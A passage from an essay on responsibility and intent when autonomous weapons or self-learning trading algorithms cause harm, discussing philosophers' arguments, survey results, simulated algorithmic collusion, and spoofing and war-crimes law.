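Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers answers part of this objection. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that adults do not fully control, yet the child is not fully responsible for them. So something can have enough agency to make its own choices but not enough to deserve punishment. Himmelreich calls such agents "merely minimal".

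But children have wishes that nobody gave them. *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility* compares machines to victims of secret manipulation. The machines may choose their actions, but their designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind those choices. If that is right, the machine is easier to excuse than its designers. Robillard's objection is therefore strong against weapons whose goals come entirely from people, including every weapon in real use described so far. It is weaker against the aircraft in Sparrow's story, because he stipulates that it can form and revise its own values.

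### What a commander controls

Himmelreich attacks the third premise by defining control. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order for which both of these are true:

- if the commander gives the order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the commander does not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound. The commander controls whether the compound is destroyed, because that depends on the order. Now suppose the commander orders the weapon to patrol a region without a radio link and attack any legitimate target. The commander does not control whether the weapon hits a particular truck, because in slightly different circumstances it would have attacked another truck or none. But the commander still controls whether the weapon poses any risk to the region's inhabitants.

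Himmelreich argues that controlling the risk of a harm is enough to be responsible for it. He imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer switches it on and the first captive dies. The killer did not control which captive would die, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

Most commanders have better intentions than this killer, so Himmelreich adds another case. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader has to answer for the decision, but deserves blame only if it was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich shows that a commander, too, can meet the control condition and may owe an explanation, but might not deserve blame if they were careful.

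Wood (2024) argues that, despite talk of autonomy, one or more people will almost always be "ultimately and obviously responsible" for decisions to deploy a weapon and for what follows. He was replying to the philosopher Isaac Taylor, who answered him in *Responsibility for What?* (2024). A commander who sends out a weapon is clearly responsible for sending it, but whether the commander is also responsible for a massacre it commits depends on how likely a massacre was and what the commander could have known about it.

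Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the example of child soldiers against Sparrow. They consider it obvious that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for killings by the children whom the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Kony wanted the killings, but Simpson and Müller think people who mean well can be responsible too. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets them drive alone is negligent, even though the learner is partly competent.

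Königs concludes from cases like these that a machine's autonomy cannot excuse carelessness or malice. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to find out whom it might hit is to blame for the injuries, however unpredictable the vehicle is. Königs then challenges those who believe in a responsibility gap to describe behaviour that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine did the damage, but not if an autonomous one did.

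*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a possible case in which everyone involved does what they can to foresee how the weapon might fail, but it interacts with its surroundings in an unexpected way and carries out an unlawful attack. Nobody was careless, so nobody seems to deserve blame. This does not quite meet the challenge, because careful people are not to blame when an ordinary machine fails either. The new feature of this case is that the result looks like a crime instead of an accident.

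Such cases may also be rarer than they seem. If a commander knows that a weapon is unpredictable, sending it into a crowded town is itself reckless. The gap is then limited to cases in which the commander had good evidence that the weapon was safe, but that evidence was misleading.

### Groups, and officers who volunteer

Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine, but an army includes many other people. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that a chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels, and that an autonomous weapon's creators and its military and civilian superiors can share responsibility in the same way. Shared responsibility does not always account for the whole harm, though. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes a ship that sinks after sloppy but routine maintenance, on an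 approved route that was riskier than the alternatives. Each person made a small mistake, and their combined blame seems too small for the deaths of the crew.

Joint decisions can leave a gap in responsibility even when the people involved have great power. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives an example from the United States, where in many states a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. The board can point out that its support would have made no difference, and so can the governor. Deciding in turn does not remove the problem, because whoever goes first cannot guarantee that the other will agree. The same could happen with a weapon that fires unless two officers both object.

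The excuse sounds unconvincing, since either refusal was enough to ensure the execution. It works only if people are responsible just for outcomes they could have prevented on their own. But the example shows that adding another person to a decision can make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that an organised group, such as a company, can be responsible in its own right. This would explain why it seemed natural for the SEC to penalise Knight Capital and charge none of its employees. List has extended the idea to AI systems, some of which might qualify as responsible agents as companies do. Taylor examined several theories of collective responsibility and found them of limited use for AI. Some do not apply to the cases in question, and others provide a kind of responsibility that does not remove the problems people associate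 with having no one responsible. For example, a defence ministry can pay compensation and change its procedures, but it cannot feel remorse.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed the more direct solution of having a senior officer accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow's complaint about unfairness is weaker if the officer has volunteered. But *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes three problems that the philosopher John Danaher found with rules that hold commanders responsible, and they apply here too. The punishment might not match what people think the officer deserves, strict rules could discourage useful machines, and many organisations have no single commander.

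Another, simpler difficulty is that offering to take the blame does not make a person guilty, as when a mother offers to go to prison for her son's crime. Maximilian Kiener has therefore suggested that people can take on answerability instead of blame, even after the harm. An officer who says "I will find out why this happened and explain it to you" has made a promise they can keep. This version of the idea seems better, although it still leaves no one who can fairly be blamed.

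### Whether a death without blame makes a war unjust

Using a weapon is not necessarily wrong, even if some of the deaths it causes are nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller compare weapons to bridges. An engineer has to build a bridge that withstands certain loads and weather. If it collapses because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making the bridge stronger would have taken money from better uses.

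With some products, nobody can judge reliability from a single case. Suppose a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in up to one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug exceeds that limit. The company may owe the patient compensation, but if the drug meets the standard and is worth having, the company deserves no blame for selling it. Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of a weapon that attacked, for example, one civilian for every 100 fighters. Matthias had dismissed such statistics, arguing that a good average does not guarantee that a particular error won't happen. Simpson and Müller reply, in effect, that people rarely have such a guarantee for anything they build.

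Civilians in an enemy country did not agree to this risk, so Simpson and Müller ask whether it would be fair to impose it. They consider 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and compare several ways of reducing deaths.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce the risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
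| Reduce it for most, raise it for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Reduce it for everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

The third policy saves more lives than the second but sacrifices a minority. The last is unequal too, but everyone is better off than if nothing were done. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like the last policy. The army that uses them no longer risks its soldiers, and enemy civilians are safer than they would be if soldiers fought instead. They set two conditions: the weapons must endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and the danger must be as low as technology allows.

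This is a better test than asking whether someone is to blame for every death, but it is hard to apply. It requires estimating how many civilians the weapon would kill and how many would die if soldiers were used instead. Armies keep most of the relevant records secret. Simpson and Müller say governments have a duty to regulate the weapons, so the government that sets the standard may also want to use them.

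Königs disputes Sparrow's first premise. The usual rules for fighting justly require an army to attack only military targets, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to use the least harmful means available. Whether an attack meets these rules depends on whom it hits, how much harm it does and what the alternatives were, not on whether anyone is to blame.

But Sparrow's main reason for the premise is respect. He thinks that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. Königs replies that a government could show respect in other ways, such as monuments to the dead or a minute's silence, and that the best way is to avoid killing civilians. The last point is strong, but a monument doesn't give relatives the reasons for the death.

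But the family in that case wants an explanation. Kneer and Christen describe how Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what the machine did, no public body that will explain its decisions to citizens, or nobody who takes the duty to prevent harm seriously enough. These gaps have different causes, so closing one may leave the others open. US Central Command's public summary of the shootdown of Lieutenant White did not explain the misidentification, though no self-learning machine was involved. Sparrow's premise is more convincing as a demand for explanations than as a demand for someone to blame, and secrecy may be a greater obstacle to explanations than autonomy is.

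### Whom people blame

Danaher argued from psychology that when something terrible happens, people want to find a wrongdoer and see them punished. If machines cause more of the harm and nobody deserves punishment for it, this desire will go unsatisfied. He called this mismatch a retribution gap and worried that people would punish scapegoats or lose trust in the law.

Kneer and Christen tested how people assign responsibility in a case based on Sparrow's. They recruited 398 people online and kept the 307 who passed their checks, of whom 103 were in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Each participant read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and that its pilot instead bombed a column of surrendering soldiers, killing all of them. Some were told that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and others that it was an AI system called EMEX2.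 Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were. Kneer and Christen asked about causal and moral responsibility separately so that participants would not confuse the two.

Participants rated the bombing as about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, and held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

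| | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more responsible the human pilot was than the AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much more responsible the general was for sending the AI than for sending the human | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general, the averages did not differ significantly between the two versions. People seem to have moved some responsibility from the pilot to the general without reducing the total. But they still held the general who sent the AI less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb.

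The average rating for the AI was clearly above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from the middle in Japan. These ratings were surprising because Sparrow had written that people "typically baulk" at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible.

The results support part of Danaher's theory, since people do look for someone to hold responsible even when philosophers see no suitable candidate. They do not show that people wanted to punish the AI or the general, because participants answered no questions about punishment. Participants also read that EMEX2 was "fully capable of taking its own decisions", which may have encouraged them to treat it as a person. The study used only one story, and each participant read only one version of it. The results also cannot establish who deserves blame, because a majority can be wrong about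 that.

They do suggest that officials could use a machine to escape blame. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on military command, warns that leaders may treat a machine's output as "moral insulation". Confidence scores and approval procedures separate leaders from the killing, so they experience it as technically authorised rather than as a personal act. The chapter recommends reasserting the responsibilities of human commanders instead of writing ethical rules for machines. Its warning concerns how leaders feel as well as whom the public blames, and a commander who feels no responsibility may take less care next time.

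Other philosophers doubt that the desire for retribution deserves so much weight. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that this desire cannot justify punishing anyone when a robot has done harm and there is no clear culprit, and that people should learn to control it, as they try to control their prejudices. Danaher himself later saw some good in the gaps, suggesting in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that delegating a tragic choice to a machine could spare people the burden of making it. This may appeal to a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients, but it is less attractive in war, where that burden may be one reason a commander hesitates to kill.

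### When the harm is money

Suppose a self-learning algorithm learns the trick that the AFM warned about, placing orders and then cancelling them, and other traders lose a total of $3 million. We can test Sparrow's premises against this case one at a time.

The programmers could not have predicted which orders the program would place. But regulators have publicly described this behaviour, so a firm that uses such a program ought to test for it. The first firm to have this problem might be blameless, but the tenth would find that hard to argue, because it could have foreseen the problem from the earlier cases. The same is true of weapons, except that armies often keep their accidents secret, which makes it harder for others to learn from them.

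The premise about control is much weaker in a market. A trading firm can limit how many shares its program may hold, how many orders it may send and how much it may lose. It can also usually stop the program at once, whereas a commander has no comparable way to stop a munition that has flown out of radio range. In Himmelreich's terms, the firm controls the risk, which it can often quantify. Knight Capital had the means of control but had not connected its account limit to the router.

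It matters even less here that nobody can punish the program. Sparrow argued that punishment requires an offender who can suffer, but the traders can get their $3 million back without anyone being punished. Königs's distinction between blame and the duty to pay is most useful in this case. The firm chose to run the program and kept the profits, which is a good reason for it to pay even if its staff were careful. Whether the firm also committed a crime depends on what intent the law requires.

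Requiring firms to repay losses also preserves their incentive to be careful. Suppose that a program earns its firm $200,000 a year and has a 10 per cent chance each year of costing other traders $3 million. Its expected harm is $300,000 a year, more than it earns. The firm has a financial reason to keep the program running unless it has to repay those losses, in which case it would do better to fix the program or switch it off, whether or not anyone would blame the firm.

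The remaining premise is that someone must be responsible for the harm. In markets, people can often undo the harm without deciding who was responsible. After the Flash Crash, the stock exchanges cancelled the trades at the most absurd prices months before the official investigation was complete, so investors could get their shares back without anyone being found responsible. Matthias observed that societies also use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Insurance can also pay the family of someone killed by a weapon, but it can't bring that person back.

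Money does not always solve the problem, however. The firm may go bankrupt before it can pay, as Knight nearly did. Someone who loses their savings may also lose their home or their health, and repayment years later will not undo that. People who have been cheated often want the firm to admit fault as well as repay them, and a firm that blames its software repays them without admitting fault.

In other cases it is hard to find the victims. Knight's trades left some investors worse off and others better off, and few could have known which group they were in. A pension saver whose fund paid slightly too much for its shares will probably never know. Repayment works worst when many programs that each work properly do the damage together. After August 2007, nobody could have worked out how much each fund owed the others, and many of the funds that caused the losses also suffered losses themselves.

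## Intent when no person planned the wrong

A firm can compensate the victims of its program even if nobody meant them any harm. Convicting someone is often harder, because the definitions of many crimes include a state of mind. Suppose two traders each offer to buy 500 shares and cancel the order a second later. The first wanted the shares until the price moved. The second never wanted them and placed the order only so that people would see it. Only the second trader has spoofed, although the exchange's records of the two orders may look the same.

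US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Without the intent requirement, the ban would criminalize market makers, who cancel most of their orders as prices change. The war crime of attacking civilians also depends on intent. A gun crew commits it by shelling a bus to kill the passengers, but not if the crew honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier.

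Lawyers distinguish several degrees of fault. People intend a result if they aim at it, and the law often treats them as intending it if they know it is practically certain. They are reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason, and negligent if they miss a risk that a careful person would have noticed. A self-learning algorithm can produce conduct that the law forbids without intent, recklessness or negligence of its own, and the people who deployed it may not have intended the conduct either.

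### How a program learns to bluff

One common form of reinforcement learning is called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation. The number estimates how much the program will earn, now and later, if it takes that action there. After each action, the program updates one number:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

- *s* is the situation and *a* is the action the program took.
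- *r* is the reward it has just received.
- *s′* is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest number in the table for any action *a′* in that situation.
- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later earnings count compared with immediate ones.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets compared with the old estimate.

Most of the time the program takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes it tries one at random, usually less often as it gains experience.

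Suppose a program sells small batches of shares all day and makes $5 on each. If γ is 0.9, a steady $5 a time is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9), or $50, so the table rates a plain sale at 50. The program may also bluff, as in the AFM's example, by placing a large buy order, selling its batch and then cancelling the buy order. The table rates this at 48, but one day the program tries it at random. The price rises, and the program makes $25. It then faces the same situation again, where the best rating is still 50. If α is 0.1, the new rating for the bluff is

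0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × (25 + 0.9 × 50) = 43.2 + 7 = 50.2

The bluff now rates higher than the plain sale, so the program will repeat it unless it is experimenting. Earning another $25 would raise the bluff's rating to about 52.2, and if the bluff kept working, its rating would approach 250.

The program's calculation would have been the same if the $25 had come from good timing, even though a person watching would say it placed the buy order only to cancel it. The example treats the trick as a single action, which makes it easy to find. A program that placed and cancelled orders as separate actions would have to learn the sequence, which it could do because γ passes the value of later steps back to earlier ones.

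### A simulated market with two informed programs

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes the best-known experiments on this subject. They tested whether Q-learning programs would learn tacit collusion, in which competitors keep their profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. In each round of the simulated market, participants trade a new asset, such as an option that is about to expire. Two programs know exactly what the asset will be worth and decide how much to buy or sell. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Other investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk, buy more when the price is low but ignore news about the asset's value. A market maker sees the combined orders of the programs and the noise traders, and sets the price.

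Each program takes as input the price and value of the previous asset and the value of the current one. Its table has 46,500 numbers, one for each combination of 31 previous prices, 10 previous values, 10 current values and 15 order sizes. It has no access to the other program's orders and cannot send it messages.

Dou and colleagues compared the programs' profits with two benchmarks. In the competitive benchmark, each trader maximises its own profit, taking the other's behaviour as given. In the cartel benchmark, the traders maximise their joint profit. Suppose an asset is worth $12 more than usual, and each unit the two traders buy raises its price by $1.

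| | Units each trader buys | Rise in price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 and $16 |
| Cartel | 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 and $18 |
| One trader cheats on the cartel | 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

The cartel earns more by buying less, which lowers the price it pays. But each member is tempted to buy more than its share, so economists expect cartels to need a way to punish cheats.

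On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the cartel profit, the programs averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs in a market with little random trading. In the example, that would be $17.50 each. In the simulation, their profits were about 10 per cent higher than under competition. Nearly all of the money came from the investors who ignored news. They would have lost most of it to competing programs anyway, but collusion increased their losses. Collusion also made prices less informative about what the assets were worth.

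### Collusion by punishment and by bad luck

The programs reached this result in one of two ways, depending on the market. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the last price was a good indication of how heavily the programs had traded. They learned to trade lightly after a moderate price movement and heavily after a large one. If one program took more than its share, the result was a round or two of heavy trading that hurt both programs. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

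Dou and colleagues checked this by forcing one program to trade more heavily for one round. That program earned more and the other lost money. In the next round both traded heavily and both did worse. When the researchers removed the last price from the information the programs received, the collusion disappeared, which is strong evidence that the remembered price sustained it.

The programs learned to trade lightly by trial and error, without having to understand what a threat is. Early on, when they were mostly acting at random, heavy trading paid well, so both came to rate it higher. Once both traded heavily all the time, it paid badly and its ratings fell. Eventually light trading had the higher rating in the situation that follows a moderate price movement. When both programs traded lightly, the next price movement was also moderate, so the same situation kept returning and light trading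 kept paying.

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could infer too little from the last price for this to work, but they still colluded because they learned badly. Suppose heavy trading brings either a $50 gain or a $30 loss with equal probability, and light trading always brings $8. Heavy trading earns more on average, $10. But a program that has a few early losses may rate heavy trading too low, stop trying it and never discover that the losses were bad luck. Early gains do less lasting damage, because the program keeps trading heavily until its results average out. Both programs therefore end up trading too cautiously, and each benefits from the other's caution. When Dou and colleagues forced one of these programs to trade heavily for a round, the other did not react.

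They call the first kind of collusion "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both kinds became weaker as the number of programs increased. An investigator would find restraint, cheating and punishment in the trading records of the price-trigger programs, much as in a human cartel, but only restraint in the records of the overcautious programs.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion because the word means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. They instead define collusion as behaviour in which traders earn more than they would under competition and each could gain temporarily by deviating at the others' expense. Brown has a point about the ordinary meaning of the word, especially for the overcautious programs, since a trader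 who becomes timid after heavy losses has done nothing wrong. But other investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

### Programs that plan a bubble

The same economists later tested programs that could plan ahead, in a simulated market that included investors who buy because the price is rising. Goldstein writes in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that when an asset's true value rose, the programs bought together, pushed the price above that value and then sold as it came back down. They profited at the expense of the investors who had followed the price. If the value rose from $100 to $105, for example, the programs might push the price to $110 before selling.

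This is harder to coordinate than restraint. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, explains that once a large bubble has formed, a trader no longer has an incentive to stick to the joint plan, and that if no large bubble forms, it is difficult to punish a trader who has abandoned it. The programs overcame both problems without communicating, by learning a more complicated set of price triggers. They settled on these destabilising strategies when enough of the other investors were following the price. Unlike the bluff, this scheme uses real trades, so a ban on spoofing would not cover it.

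These results come from simulations, and nobody has shown this in live trading. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. The programs in the collusion experiments are also simple, and they are given each asset's exact value, which no real trader has. Their behavior took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to stabilize. At one round a second, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years of trading days. But a firm could train its programs much faster in a simulated market, and Dou and colleagues write that hedge funds often do this before trading real money with them.

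Goldstein also addresses external validity, the usual concern that people may behave differently outside a laboratory than in it. He argues that this is less of a problem with AI traders because "they do not know the difference between the two". In slides on the same research, Goldstein (2026) claimed more cautiously that such experiments are "less subject to" these concerns. The argument works well for a program whose only inputs are three numbers. But it only shows that the program would behave the same way in an identical real market, and the main doubt is whether real markets are similar enough. Real markets have many more participants, who change their programs and sometimes go out of business. The experiments establish that programs can learn collusion and manipulation without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens.

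### Coscia and the programmer who testified

In 2011 Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, used two programs that placed small orders he wanted filled and much larger orders on the other side of the market. The large orders moved the price towards the small ones, and the programs cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second. He made about $1.4 million in around ten weeks. In 2015 he became the first person convicted under the US ban on spoofing. He was sentenced to three years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

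The prosecutors proved Coscia's intent largely from the design of the programs. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, as soon as any of them began to trade, or once the small orders had traded in full. The results on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange fitted this design, as about 36 per cent of Coscia's small orders traded there, compared with 0.08 per cent of the large ones.

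Coscia argued that honest traders also place orders they may cancel, such as orders that expire unless they trade immediately. The judges replied that those traders want their orders to trade if the conditions are right, whereas a spoofer never wants the spoof orders to trade.

A self-learning algorithm could produce the same trading record. Prosecutors would still have the 0.08 per cent figure, but they would have no programmer who had been told to build a decoy and no written rule for cancelling the orders. The figures would prove a pattern of behaviour, but not that any person had intended it.

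### Thakkar and the limits of blaming the programmer

Prosecutors have also tried to convict a programmer for a customer's spoofing. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote software for Navinder Sarao, the London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. One function kept moving Sarao's orders to the back of the queue at their price, where they were least likely to trade, and cancelled all of them if any part of one traded.

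At Thakkar's trial in Chicago in 2019, Sarao testified for the prosecution. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy before the jury began deliberating, because the prosecutors had not shown that the two men had agreed to spoof. The jury could not reach a verdict on whether Thakkar had knowingly helped Sarao, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

The function looks suspicious, and a jury had convicted Coscia on similar evidence about design. But Coscia commissioned his programs and traded with them himself, so their design was good evidence of what he wanted. Thakkar built his program to a customer's order, so prosecutors also had to prove that he knew what it was for and meant to help. That would be even harder to prove against someone who had written a general learning program, since it might contain no suspicious function.

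### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counted when two programs made a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a market maker on it. In April 2017 a mistake by Quoine cut its platform off from outside prices, and the order book emptied. B2C2's program then used its fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine's software closed some customers' positions by buying ether at that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

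Under Singapore law, a contract may be invalid if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake. The trades were made by programs, which cannot know things, so the majority considered what Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 founder who wrote its program, had known. They asked whether, at any time between writing the program and the trades, he had known that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when market data failed, so the contracts stood. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have recognised an obvious error.

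The majority's approach works when a program does only what its programmer wrote. Boonen chose the number 10, so it made sense to ask him why. The program that learned to bluff did so without its designers planning it, so a court that examined their thinking would find that they wanted to make money and perhaps never thought of misleading anyone. Mance's approach works better for such programs because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking when they wrote the code.

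### European rules on misleading orders

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, relies less on intent. An order can count as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The regulation explicitly covers orders and cancellations by trading algorithms. A trader can defend an order by showing that it was placed for a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice.

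Under this test, a regulator could act against the program that learned to bluff without finding anyone who had planned it. The regulator would show that the buy orders misled other traders, and the firm would struggle to give a legitimate reason for them. But the penalties would be fines and similar measures. A separate EU directive requires member states to make serious market manipulation a crime only when someone commits it intentionally, so intent matters again when prison is a possibility.

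Tacit collusion is a bigger gap. Dou and colleagues write that existing competition enforcement relies on finding communication or evidence of shared intent, and their programs produce neither. Goldstein explains that regulators adopted this approach because they believed people would struggle to sustain collusion without talking to one another. That reason doesn't apply to programs if they can easily collude without communicating.

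### Intent in the war crime of attacking civilians

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition into a town, knowing from tests that it mistakes one bus in 20 for a troop carrier, and it destroys a bus full of civilians. The commander did not want this or think it was certain, but knew of a serious risk and took it.

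International judges have disagreed about whether such recklessness is enough. An earlier treaty, the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, uses the word "wilfully". In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded troops besieging Sarajevo. The ICC has required more than recklessness. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites the court's 2008 decision in the case of Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui for the rule that the crime requires direct intent. The commander in the example might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the ICC's.

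A small risk becomes a near certainty when it is repeated often enough. If each munition has a 1 per cent chance of hitting civilians by mistake, the commander can expect any one launch to hit none. But if an army launches 1,000 of them, the chance that none hits civilians is less than one in 20,000. The Rome Statute's general rule on intent includes awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which seems to cover civilian hits over the campaign as a whole. A court would probably still hesitate to convict, because the crime is directing an attack against civilians and each munition was meant for a military target, and because ordinary shells also go astray at a predictable rate.

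### Bo and Heller on mistakes in war

Bo was replying to Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes. In 2023 Heller argued that mistakes by autonomous weapons create no special problem, because a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime either. In his view, the gap in accountability would matter only if it were larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers.

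Suppose soldiers wrongly hit civilians in 20 of 1,000 attacks, and a court could convict someone for four of those 20. Machines wrongly hit civilians in five of 1,000 attacks, and nobody can be convicted for any of them. The number of wrongful attacks for which nobody can be convicted falls from 16 to five, so the gap is smaller on Heller's measure. But the chance of a conviction after a wrongful attack also falls, from one in five to zero.

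Bo accepts that there is already a gap but denies that it is inevitable. It exists partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm and governments lack the will to investigate the rest. She also thinks the word "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process. One person estimates the likely casualties, another supplies the intelligence and a third approves the strike, so each can blame the others. Software adds more people to this chain, including those who label the training data. Bo therefore objects to comparing soldiers' errors with machines' errors as if the two could be separated.

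Bo expects the law to change so that courts ask less often whether someone wanted to hit civilians and more often whether they knew of the risk or could have foreseen it. She also expects courts to deal more often with failures to act, since people will increasingly supervise attacks that machines carry out. When she wrote, nobody had yet faced prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so this is a prediction.

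In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller answered most of Bo's criticisms but did not return to criminal intent. His main test is whether a weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would in the same situation, and he says the state that wants to use it must show this. He asks what moral objection remains if the weapon passes. He also points out that targeting rules mostly depend on visible behaviour. A soldier who wants to surrender may still be a lawful target until he raises his hands or shows a white flag, and Heller thinks a machine could learn to recognise such signs.

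This is a good answer to the claim that only a human mind can apply the rules. But it concerns what an attacker has to know about the target, and a criminal court also has to decide what the attacker intended. A weapon that met Heller's test would still sometimes kill the wrong people, and he does not explain when someone should face trial for those deaths. Bo's case for punishing recklessness is compatible with Heller's argument, because an army could use the weapons that kill the fewest civilians and still prosecute a commander who used one where it was known to fail.

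### Effects, recklessness or design

The law can deal with missing intent by judging conduct by its effects, as the EU rules largely do. This suits fines and repayments, because it protects other traders whatever the program's designers intended. But it can also penalize people who made an honest mistake. A literal reading of the EU test might cover the $444 billion order that a Citigroup trader entered by accident, since it gave a very misleading signal about supply. Tacit collusion is also difficult to judge by its effects, because a regulator has to estimate what profits would have been under competition. Dou and colleagues could calculate this because they had built the market themselves. In war, a criminal law based only on effects would make criminals of soldiers such as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

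Judging the deployer's recklessness avoids convicting people for honest mistakes. A trading firm that knew of the AFM's warning about the bluff and ignored it would be reckless. In the United States, convicting it of spoofing would need a change in the law or its interpretation, because recklessness is not enough under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, although the same statute bans reckless disregard for orderly trading at the close of the market. A serious weakness of this approach is that someone is reckless only if they know of the risk, so a firm or an army could protect itself by not looking for problems. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the ignorance must first be proved deliberate.

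Investigators can also infer intent from a program's design, as they did with Coscia. For a self-learning algorithm, they would look at the reward, the permitted actions and any warnings the designers received. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, doubts that people will always be able to do this, because an AI agent's decision rule may not translate into human concepts. But investigators can learn a good deal without interpreting the rule. Dou and colleagues learned how their programs colluded by forcing one to deviate and by removing the last price from the programs' inputs. A regulator with access to a firm's program could run similar tests.

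Such tests show what a program does and what sustains that behavior, but they can't show that a person wanted it. A harmless design also doesn't guarantee good results. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory might prevent price-trigger collusion but make the overcautious kind worse. A firm might limit memory to comply with the law and still end up with a program that colludes.

For criminal punishment, recklessness seems the best standard of the three, with design as part of the evidence. Effects are a better basis for fines and compensation, where a wrong decision takes someone's money rather than their liberty. People may also form intent after a program has started to learn. If an employee reads the logs, sees that the extra $20 a sale comes from orders that the program always cancels, and leaves it running, the firm can no longer say that nobody there meant to mislead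 other traders. A commander who learns that a munition has misidentified a bus as a troop carrier, and sends another into the same town without fixing the fault, has less excuse than before the first launch.

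## How much control the supervising person has

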